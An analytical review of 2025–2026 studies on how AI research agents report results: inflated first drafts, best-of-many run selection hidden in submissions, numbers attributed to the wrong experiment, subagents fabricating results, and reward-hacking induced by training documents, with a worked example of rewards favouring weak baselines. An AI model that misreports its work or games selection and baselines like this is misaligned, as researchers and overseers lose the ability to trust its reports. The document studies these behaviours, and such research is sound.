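In the first draft, the agent had nevertheless stressed the positives and played down serious limitations. People had to point out degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results, and Trehan and Chopra used a round of editing to tone down optimistic claims. An agent's published paper can therefore look more candid than its first draft.

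Trehan and Chopra compare this behaviour to "p-hacking and eureka-ing", a phrase used in October 2025 by a team at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. P-hacking usually means trying different analyses until one looks significant. Trehan and Chopra use the phrase for models that treat errors as a signal or mediocre results as exciting.

Two teams that used agents for real research describe the same tendency, but neither reports how often it occurs. Trehan and Chopra tried only four ideas, noted the failures they observed without counting them, and used models from 2025.

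### The best of many nearly identical runs

More recent models have also produced gains that mostly disappeared when checked. InnovationEval, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, measures whether an agent can discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the model has never seen. In the first version, the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt by recent frontier models achieved 15% of that technique's gain, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

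*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose reports made their results look better than they were. The agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. After the evaluators removed the selection that fell outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

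Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates the result more than choosing one run overall. Suppose an agent makes $n$ equally good runs and tests each on $D$ datasets, where luck moves every score independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over the datasets cancels some of the luck, so the two kinds of selection produce different expected gains:

$$\text{best single run}=\frac{E_n\,\sigma}{\sqrt{D}},\qquad \text{best run for each dataset}=E_n\,\sigma .$$

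Here $E_n$ is the expected best of $n$ tries, as in the tuning example. With ten runs, four datasets and a standard deviation of 1 point, the best single run appears 0.77 points better than it is. Choosing the best run separately for each dataset doubles that to 1.54 points, and the reported scores may not all come from the same trained model.

A related problem affects systems that repeatedly revise an agent and keep the version with the best validation score. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) re-evaluated the gains recorded in eight such runs and attributes most of them to noise. An agent can report such a false gain without realizing it is false. The transcripts from InnovationEval make that explanation less plausible there. InnovationEval is the clearest recent evidence of positive framing through selection, but so far it covers only one human technique, and the task explicitly asked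 for an improvement.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark, gives an agent a published paper and a scientist's idea for a follow-up, then has the agent do the research and write it up. The 15 problems came from 10 scientists in fields from quantum computing to materials science. No agent's paper met the standard the scientists had set.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged whether each paper matched the agent's code and records, and only 21 passed every integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then grouped these verdicts by type.

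| What the judge checked | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|
| Paper matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| Baselines reported honestly | 8% |
| No selective reporting | 5% |
| No results typed into the code | 1% |

The judge therefore rarely found selective reporting or dishonest baselines. It may have missed some cases, because a judge can detect an omitted run only if the run left a trace in the files.

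Typical failures were small overstatements. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine. A third described an "identical schedule" across conditions, but the records showed that the schedules differed. Readers rely on statements like that to judge whether a baseline was treated fairly.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand to check whether agents had invented their numbers. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 didn't appear in the available files. Those six may not be invented either, since an agent can calculate a number without saving it. After correcting for how they had sampled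 the claims, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run.

Searching the files for the reported number missed 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. In one case, an agent reported a baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. In another, an agent reported the result of one seed as an average over several.

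The misplaced numbers are strong evidence of unreliable reporting. They are only weak evidence of positive framing, even though these examples look self-serving, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not record whether each error made the agent's method look better or worse. Careless copying should produce errors in both directions, so counting them would help distinguish it from positive framing. If all 47 wrong-source numbers had a direction and the errors were independent, 31 or more would favour the agent's method only about 2% of the time by chance.

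Agents seem to have fabricated results more often in earlier tests, or at least the fabrication was easier to find. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that reported fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure combines fabricated results with invalid ones, so it can't show how much fabrication has fallen.

### Agents that gave up their headline claims

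The main evidence against a general positive bias comes from the "shadow evaluations" of Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not have looked up the answers or learned them in pretraining. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and access to GPUs. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would, knowing that an AI system had written it.

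One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other required a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Although the agents' work was poor, Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Their review covered the agents' raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. Both agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

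The personality agent had planned to report that trained traits would carry over to behaviours outside the training data. It dropped the claim after an early test found no effect. It then replicated the negative result on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a second model family.

After an automated reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran stronger experiments. One compared its method, which changes a model's weights, with a rival that steers the model through its internal activations, giving both the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's main claim. According to the human grader, the agent in effect conceded in the final paper that changing weights was no better than steering activations once the two methods had matching capacity.

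In this example, the agent ran a fairer comparison than many of the human-written papers on optimizers and LoRA did, and it reported that its own method had no advantage. But it ran the test after a harsh review, so it might not have done so unprompted. The methods may also have been tuned unequally, even though they had the same training budget.

The detector agent also kept a negative result when it could have reported a positive one. When it repeated its work on a second tabular model, the results at first seemed to reverse its negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

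This behaviour surprised many of the people involved. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Seven of 11 expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick its results, and four of 11 expected it to misreport or lie about whether an experiment had succeeded. The respondents had not seen the research questions, but they knew the full details of the scaffold.

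Some behaviour in the logs was closer to what the researchers expected. Subagents, helpers that the main agent can start for individual tasks, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five. Both main agents also gave too much weight to a favourable review from the most lenient automated reviewer and cited it in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical.

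The detector paper reported its failures openly, but its one positive claim rested on doubtful baselines. Its alternative detector beat two established methods, Detectron and D3M, on artificially altered data. But the agent had written its own version of D3M although the original code was public, and the grader asked for a comparison between the two. The paper also didn't compare its detector with these methods on data that had changed naturally, where the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 would be chance).

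Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own scaffold. The agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and also reported a negative finding. Falling back on negative results was therefore not limited to one model or scaffold, although the study covered only two research questions and three main runs.

The setup may have encouraged the agents to report failures openly. The agents were told that reviewers would judge their work against the conference's criteria, and automated reviewers criticised it repeatedly. They also had to produce a paper and could not stop and report that they had nothing worth publishing. If every idea for a positive result failed, a paper on the negative results was the obvious way to meet that requirement.

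### Thin evidence for a negative result

Kirgis and colleagues complain that the agents rejected ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as substantive findings. They call these results underpowered, meaning that the experiments had too little chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose an idea either does nothing or improves a score by 1 point on average, and that its effect varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points. With $n$ datasets and the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of detecting the real improvement is approximately

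$$\text{power}=1-\Phi\!\left(1.96-\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\right).$$

The table also gives the probability that the idea works after the experiment finds no significant gain, assuming a 50% chance beforehand.

| Datasets | Chance of detecting a real gain | Chance that the idea works, after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% |
| 20 | 61% | 29% |
| 32 | 81% | 16% |

A null result on five datasets barely changes the odds that an idea works. An agent that drops every idea after one test of this size will discard four out of five working ideas. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents tried their most ambitious and original hypotheses first, so they dropped their best ideas and were left with the weakest approach.

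In the personality project, the agent found that training a model changed its style but did not make it behave harmfully. The grader suspected that small training sets were largely responsible, because such harmful behaviour is hard to produce even when researchers are trying to. If the training was too weak to produce the behaviour, the negative result is weak evidence about whether personality traits affect it.

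The detector paper had a different fault, an unsupported generalization that more data alone would not have fixed. The agent tested several signals from inside the tabular model and found that none beat methods that don't use the model's internals. The grader, who had worked on the same problem, agreed that those signals don't work. But the agent also concluded that no internal signal could help, which the grader called "a huge leap".

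Both agents had the resources to do better. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and the detector agent still had more than 100 hours left after rejecting all six of its approaches. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later raised, and the agents usually responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Those changes made the papers more accurate but did not make the experiments more informative.

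Kirgis and colleagues don't count any of this as reward hacking, a term they would reserve for a paper that deceives its evaluator into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators disagreed and thought that settling early on a negative result was similar. The disagreement matters for counting null results, because anyone who simply counts negative papers as evidence that agents report failure honestly gives a carefully tested negative result the same weight as one the agent settled on too early.

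### A workshop that wanted negative results

The best-known negative result by an agent came from the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and university collaborators. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. It would probably have been accepted, but the team withdrew it as planned.

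This is weak evidence against positive-result bias, because a negative result counted as a success at the workshop. It was called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and invited work on the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed. Yamada and colleagues prompted the system with that theme, filtered its output at each stage, and chose the three submissions partly for how well they fitted the topic.

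The paper therefore shows that a model asked to write up a failure can do it well enough to satisfy reviewers. It can't show what the system would have written for an ordinary conference, where reviewers expect improvements. The jailbreak paper at Agents4Science is better evidence on that question because its agents set out to build a working detector and changed course when it failed. Even so, people had to correct the paper's optimistic first draft.

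### Honest but hollow papers

A paper can also describe its experiments accurately, admit every limitation and still have almost nothing to report. The detector paper comes close to this. Its grader called its honesty commendable and its statement of limitations excellent, but gave it the lowest possible score for quality. Some of Codex's small pilot studies in ResearchArena were similar.

Agent-written papers that report null results from limited experiments count against the claim that agents turn every failure into a success. But they don't show that agents produce useful null results, because a limited experiment would probably have found nothing whether or not the idea worked. These papers would still pass an evaluation that checks only whether a paper matches the records of its experiments.

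In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of failures. They ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 research tasks based on published papers. Seventy of the tasks were open-ended, with no score for the agent to aim for. Experts examined complete records of the runs and identified 45 recurring failure patterns. An automated judge with access to the code, logs and data then searched all 800 runs for these patterns.

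Fei and colleagues conclude that agents don't habitually check what they wrote against what they found, revise it when the two disagree, or ask whether their approach was sound. Checking the text against the findings would catch inflated claims, but a hollow paper's text and findings already agree, so only asking whether the approach was sound would catch it.

That question is also harder to answer consistently. The experts agreed more readily on whether a report contradicted its code than on the quality of an agent's reasoning. Counts of hollow papers will therefore be less reliable than counts of false statements, and positive framing could look more common than premature negative conclusions only because it is easier to identify.

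### Does the error always go the same way?

The evidence so far doesn't support a single direction of error across models, dates and venues.

| Project | Models | What the agent had to deliver | Main reporting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-idea pipeline | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | A paper on a new idea | Success claimed after failed runs |
| InnovationEval | Recent frontier models, October 2026 | A gain to match a published technique | Best of many runs submitted |
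| Into the Unknown | Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | A follow-up to a published paper | Paper and records disagree, direction unknown |
| Shadow evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | A paper answering an open question | Negative conclusions from thin evidence |

The results do not fit a simple shift from inflated reporting in 2025 to candid reporting by mid-2026, because the agents in InnovationEval were still selecting flattering runs in the autumn. The company that built the model does not explain the difference either, since Claude models made positive errors in the four-idea pipeline and negative ones in the shadow evaluations.

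The difference in tasks fits the pattern better. Agents in InnovationEval were asked for a measured gain, and they found ways to report one. In the shadow evaluations, the task was to produce a publishable answer to an open question, and a negative paper could do that. This comparison is only suggestive, because the projects also differed in their instructions, scaffolds and methods of checking. Nobody seems to have given the same agent the same failed experiment and varied only the venue's requirements.

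How strictly people check also affects the verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 appeared in both the shadow evaluations and Into the Unknown. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception in support of a better story and found no significant misrepresentation in its two main projects. Into the Unknown failed a paper for a single mismatch with its records, even one that didn't make the result look better, and none of the model's 15 papers passed.

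Reports seem to be getting more accurate in some model families. On Into the Unknown, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity checks on 6 of 15 papers and the newer GPT-6 Astra on 11. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed on none, while Opus 5.5 passed on 4. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which could have raised its own pass rate. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again, OpenAI's agents still did best as a group, but twice as many papers passed overall.

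Agents may also become less likely to conclude too early that an idea doesn't work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design a series of experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score. Models that choose more informative experiments should abandon fewer good ideas by mistake. But each TasteVal task produces a score, so the result doesn't show how a model would write up a project in which nothing worked.

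## The case for imitation of published papers

Experiments show that changing a model's training documents can change its behavior, which gives the imitation hypothesis some support. But none of these experiments used machine-learning papers, and agents differ from human authors in ways that copying alone doesn't explain.

### Four premises and three meanings of "inherit"

The argument for imitation needs four premises:

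1. Published papers show the two habits.
2. Training on text gives a model practices as well as facts.
3. Those practices survive post-training.
4. What agents do matches the papers in detail.

The first premise has good evidence for weak baselines, at least in the subfields people have checked. The evidence for missing null results is thinner, and much of it comes from other sciences.

"Inherit" can also mean at least three things. An agent might copy how authors set up experiments, for example by running a baseline with default settings because many papers do. It might overestimate how often ideas succeed because it has read about so many successes. Or papers it retrieves during a project might mislead it. If an agent takes its AdamW settings from a paper that under-tuned AdamW, its baseline will be weak even if it learned nothing about baselines in training. A developer could fix that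 last problem by changing what the agent retrieves, without retraining the model.

### Documents that changed behaviour

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model would pick up reward hacking from reading about it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program. The researchers generated two sets of artificial documents, neither of which contained an example of a hack. One set described a Claude that always hacks rewards when it can, and the other described a Claude that never does.

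They continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited hacking. The largest model in their main series hacked 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after the first set and 3.5% after the second. But one model didn't hack more after the first set, and another didn't hack less after the second.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the documents from the start of pretraining, which is closer to how a model encounters research papers. They trained four 6.9-billion-weight models on data that differed only in the text about AI. The models then answered questions that offered an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown.

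| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI that misbehaves | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI that behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text. Those about good behaviour had a large effect that extended to other questions, but the effect of those about misbehaviour was modest and didn't extend to them.

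Text can therefore change what a model does as well as what it knows. But in both experiments the documents described how AI systems behave, and a model playing an AI assistant could apply the description to itself. A paper with an under-tuned baseline contains a human author's choice, usually without comment, and makes no claim about how AI systems behave. Neither experiment tested whether a model picks up such choices more or less easily than behavior described in documents. It might do so more easily because in pretraining it learns to predict what authors write next, or less easily because nothing in the paper indicates that an assistant would make the same choice.

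### What remains after post-training

Research agents run on models that have had extensive post-training, which could remove behaviors learned from documents. In the reward-hacking study, realistic post-training eliminated the increase in test overwriting and nearly all of the increase in deception. Small increases in subtler reward hacking remained, although Hu and colleagues warn that some may not be statistically significant.

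In the pretraining study, the documents about good behaviour still had an effect after post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. However, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaviour also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier for post-training to target. If so, a model trained on papers with weak baselines won't necessarily use weak baselines itself, provided that post-training discourages them.

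Tice and colleagues used a fairly simple form of post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a follow-up with a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of the same documents, then rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics and coding. The documents still affected its answers to questions that resembled them. But reading about good rather than bad behaviour made no consistent difference in realistic chats and agent tasks, including coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating. Weakening a baseline is more like cheating on a coding test than answering a multiple-choice question, so this result counts against the third premise.

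Documents can also change what a model learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical further training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Hu and colleagues saw a related effect. Supervised training had made talk of maximising reward rare in all their models, but when they then rewarded hacking, the models trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more than the others. Papers might likewise leave a tendency that appears only when a model is rewarded for winning, in which case imitation and reward would both be causes.

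Models that learn to hack rewards often start misbehaving in other ways too. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, trained the open model Llama 3.3 on them, and then rewarded it on coding problems with incorrect tests. They hoped that a model with a favourable view of hacking would learn to hack without misbehaving in other ways.

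The documents changed the model's stated opinion, and it defended reward hacking even when challenged. But it still became misaligned after learning to hack, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A different set of documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a connection the model didn't already make, and that link lasted through the later training. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an existing one.

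If the same is true of research practice, a few documents added later may not easily undo what a model learned about baselines in pretraining, and a model's answers to questions about weak baselines may not predict what it does in an experiment.

Post-training may also weaken human habits in general. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people on a large collection of psychology experiments. Post-training made the models less like people, with an average effect size that grew from 0.02 for the Qwen2 family to 0.16 for the newer Qwen3.5. Even the larger effect is small, and the experiments did not cover research practice. But if research habits follow the same trend, imitation should explain less about newer models than about older ones.

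### Do models expect too many ideas to work?

A model that learned its expectations from published successes should be too optimistic about new ideas. In the largest relevant study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the research questions from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 models propose hypotheses. Human authors proposed a null hypothesis, that an effect is absent, in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the papers where humans had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Giving models web search didn't close the gap.

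Trehan and Chopra blamed their agents' optimism on post-training that rewards agreeable answers. If that were the main reason for the missing null hypotheses, base models, which haven't been through post-training, should propose more of them. Bao and colleagues found no consistent difference between base and post-trained models. This is some of the best evidence that an aversion to null results can come from pretraining.

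Simple copying doesn't explain the result either, because a model that matched its training data would propose null hypotheses about as often as human authors do. Models may instead favour the most common kind of answer. If 99% of hypotheses predict an effect, a model that always gives the most common kind will never propose a null. Bao and colleagues similarly suggest that rare forms of reasoning fade when a model compresses its training data. The human authors also had preliminary results and practical experience, from which some of them may have learned that an effect was missing.

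The study excluded arXiv, where most machine-learning preprints appear, partly because models have probably read those papers and partly because computing papers rarely state hypotheses in this form. It also measured what models propose, not how they report results. When Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing their content, the share of null statements stayed the same, so a model that edits a human's null result doesn't necessarily remove it.

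In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how optimistic models are about machine-learning research. They reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, leaving out the results, and labelled 641 sound and 458 unsound based on the ICLR reviewers' scores for the full papers. They asked 12 models whether each proposal's planned experiments could properly test its idea.

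| Instructions to the model | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

The reviewers had seen results that the models hadn't, so Ho and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. A base model from the Qwen3.5 family behaved much like its instruction-tuned version, which again suggests that the optimism was there before post-training.

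The second row of the table makes it harder to call this optimism a settled belief about research. A stricter instruction made the models harsh instead of lenient, but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The standard result may reflect how generously a model answers by default, which developers or users can change with a one-sentence instruction.

Two other projects had models predict research outcomes, but their results can't show whether the models overestimate the chance of success. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system predicted which of two AI research ideas would work better and was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models for a similar task, using 11,488 pairs of ideas. A model that gives every idea too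 high a probability of success can still rank two ideas correctly. Lee's proposed test with clinical trials would avoid this problem because the model would estimate each trial's probability of success.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate the probability that biological hypotheses were true, such as a claim that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 related experimental results, and half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, but their estimates were too low overall. Their squared error was no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

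This counts against the idea that models overestimate success in general, but they could still overestimate it in machine-learning research. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half would be true, unlike in the original data, so a low starting estimate might be reasonable outside the test. Many of the hypotheses also came from large screens, which record failures as routinely as successes, and the model proposed none of them.

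The study also found that models overreact to evidence. Suppose a result should multiply the odds that a hypothesis is true by $r$. Igoe and colleagues measured a quantity $\beta$, which equals 1 if the model changes its estimate by the right amount and is below 1 if it overreacts. Roughly, the model multiplies the odds by

$$r^{1/\beta}.$$

If a result should double the odds of a hypothesis, a probability of 50% should rise to 67%. A model with $\beta=0.5$ would raise it to 80%. The smaller open model Qwen3 had a $\beta$ of 0.13 when it answered without written reasoning, which would raise the probability above 99%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less than Qwen3 but more than the best model that Igoe and colleagues trained for the task, which had a $\beta$ of 0.89.

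An agent that overreacts could declare success after one good run and abandon a good idea after one bad run. Agents have made both mistakes, and an agent can make either one without believing that most ideas succeed.

### The null result gap

Chauhan has tried to measure how misleading a literature is for a model that learns from it. The *null result gap* is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up:

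$$\Delta=P(\text{presented as successful}\mid\text{published})-P(\text{holds up}\mid\text{published}).$$

Chauhan assumes that the psychology literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful. In a large replication project, about 36% of 100 studies held up, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan chose these fields because they have good data on replication, and gives no estimate for machine learning.

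The gap measures how many published successes are false. Despite its name, it doesn't count missing null results, because both shares concern only published hypotheses. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, find that 30 work, and publish only those 30. Every published claim holds up, so the gap is zero. A model trained on those papers would still learn only from successes, although 70% of the ideas failed.

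Chauhan also estimates how much a research agent could amplify the gap as it retrieves papers, writes about them and passes its work to an automated reviewer. Each stage has its own multiplier:

$$1.4\times1.3\times1.2\approx2.18.$$

Chauhan chose these values with related studies in mind but did not measure them in a working agent. With a multiplier of 1.1 at every stage, the total would be 1.33. Chauhan's definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the formula cannot represent an agent that corrects the literature's bias. For psychology, the formula gives 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22. A difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, so Chauhan treats the result as an index and not a probability.

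Some of the supporting evidence has little to do with positive results. For example, the multiplier for automated review is based partly on a finding that GPT-4 tends to prefer whichever answer comes first. Automated reviewers in ResearchArena counted candid negative results as a strength, so that multiplier could be below 1.

The retrieval stage of the model covers papers an agent reads during a project. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that people have a limited supply of self-control. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication in 2016 found little effect. An agent that retrieves only the early studies could recommend new treatments based on the theory, even if it read them all correctly. Chauhan also cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, and none of the reports mentioned the problems.

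Retrieved papers can mislead a model, but they don't seem to be the main source of its optimism. Models proposed few null hypotheses and approved most unsound designs even when they had no papers to consult. In SoundnessBench, an evaluator that searched the literature still approved 66% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

### Do agents behave like the papers?

If agents simply copy published papers, they should make similar mistakes at similar rates. The available comparisons are rough because they come from different fields and tasks.

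| Practice | Human-written papers | Models and research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the new method more than the baseline | Found in work on optimizers and LoRA | No published count |
| Proposing that an effect is absent | 0.8% of papers, outside machine learning | Less often, in all 26 models tested |
| Presenting a negative result as the main finding | None of 232 abstracts on machine learning for fluid equations | At least 9 of 117 ResearchArena papers |
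| Reporting scores for baselines nobody ran | Not known to be common | Found in ResearchArena papers |

Models propose null hypotheses less often than human authors do (second row), but agents seem to report negative results more often (third row). ResearchArena told its agents to report results that contradicted their hypotheses, which may explain the third row. If so, a short instruction outweighed whatever the agents had learned from the papers.

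Imitation of published papers also can't easily explain why agents differ so much. In ResearchArena, Kimi Code's papers contradicted their own records far more often than Codex's, although both agents had the same guidelines. Developers rarely disclose all their training data, but Bao and colleagues note that it typically includes the full text of arXiv papers. If the two models learned from many of the same papers, most of that difference must have another cause. Imitation could still explain habits that all models share.

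A model that fabricates baselines could still be imitating the form of published papers. The fabrication looks like strong evidence against imitation because researchers are not known to regularly publish scores for methods they never ran. But most of the experimental papers the model has read describe the methods and then give a results table with a score for every baseline. A model trained to predict text might fill in such a table whether or not it has the scores. This explanation is untested, and it poorly fits the Kimi Code paper whose program generated random variation around invented scores, which took more than filling in a familiar table.

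Unequal tuning is also hard to copy because papers seldom list every configuration their authors tried, so a model usually can't learn from them that a team tried 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline. It can learn only from what authors write down, such as a single fixed learning rate, an outdated baseline or a note that the baseline used default settings. Imitation is therefore a plausible cause of those choices, but a less likely cause of a model tuning its own method more than the baseline. Published code may add some information, though it usually contains only the settings that authors kept, not those they discarded.

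The training data also includes criticism of weak baselines. The studies that exposed them in fluid dynamics, optimizers and LoRA are published papers, and conferences publish reviewing guides and checklists with questions about experimental settings. The pretraining study suggests that a small number of documents can have a large effect, so these warnings could matter even if ordinary papers greatly outnumber them. In that study, the documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training text, and they often described a system that considered a harmful action and decided against it. Critical studies of baselines similarly describe a mistake and explain why researchers should avoid it.

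Another possible reply is that a model imitates authors when it writes a paper and reviewers when it judges one. This could explain why Trehan and Chopra's evaluating agent noticed a broken baseline that the coding agent had ignored. The explanation fits SoundnessBench less well. ICLR publishes its reviews, so models were probably trained on many of them. Yet under the standard instructions, the models approved about 84% of the proposals, while the ICLR reviewers' scores put 58% in the sound group.

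## The case for reward

Training that rewards good outcomes can make a model claim successes it didn't have. Several experiments show this by comparing models before and after such training, but they used shopping advice, mathematics and code, not research papers. The clearest evidence from research agents concerns a simpler mechanism, in which the scaffold keeps the attempt with the best scores and the model doesn't change.

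### Where outcomes count

Outcomes can shape an agent's papers at three points. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score higher more likely. In *preference training*, people or other models rate answers, and training moves the model toward the answers they prefer. In a scaffold's selection step, a program or a model keeps the most promising of several attempts and discards the rest. Unlike the two kinds of training, selection doesn't change the model's weights.

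Each route needs its own premises to explain weak baselines and missing null results.

| Route | First premise | Second premise | Third premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on task scores | A weaker baseline or a hidden failure raises the score | The model does these things often enough for training to reinforce them | The habit carries over to research outside training |
| Preference training | Judges prefer reports of success | Judges can't tell real success from apparent success | The habit carries over to research papers |
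| Selection by the scaffold | Attempts differ in how flattering their results are | The selector favours the flattering ones | No later step corrects the choice |

Outsiders can rarely check the premises about training for a particular agent. Ding and colleagues point out that developers who release a research agent typically include the model and its training data, but not a version of the reward that others can rerun.

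### Paying for the margin over the baseline

Suppose a developer trains an agent to invent methods and pays it by how far each one beats the baseline:

$$R=M-B .$$

Here $M$ is the new method's score and $B$ is the baseline's, and the agent runs both. The reward rises by one point if the method scores one point higher or if the baseline scores one point lower.

The agent can lower $B$ without faking anything. Suppose it has 21 runs to divide between two equally good methods, whose scores vary as in the earlier example of twenty tries against one. If the new method gets $n$ runs, the expected reward is $E_n-E_{21-n}$.

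| Runs for the new method | Runs for the baseline | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | −0.05 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.87 |

The least fair comparison earns the highest reward. A check for invented results would not detect the unfairness, because every number in the resulting paper would be real.

How strongly training reinforces a behaviour also depends on how often the model produces it. Suppose 5% of attempts find a method that is truly 1.5 points better, 40% leave the baseline 1.5 points too low, and the rest show no gain. Both kinds of apparent gain receive the same reward, but weak baselines are eight times as common, so they account for about eight-ninths of the rewarded attempts.

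Those starting rates could come from papers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small language models trained from scratch on puzzle games, using examples from an ideal player. When the researchers made the player rarely switch to another option, reinforcement learning didn't discover switching and made it even rarer. Similarly, a model that has seldom seen anyone retune a baseline may seldom try it, so a reward for fair comparisons would have few attempts to reinforce. In that case, the model would learn the habit through imitation before reward strengthened it.

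Developers can close the loophole by not letting the agent control the baseline. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) supplied the baseline code and rewarded each idea for its own score. They also froze the evaluation settings because, early in development, models had several times changed the program in a way that leaked the tokens it was supposed to predict.

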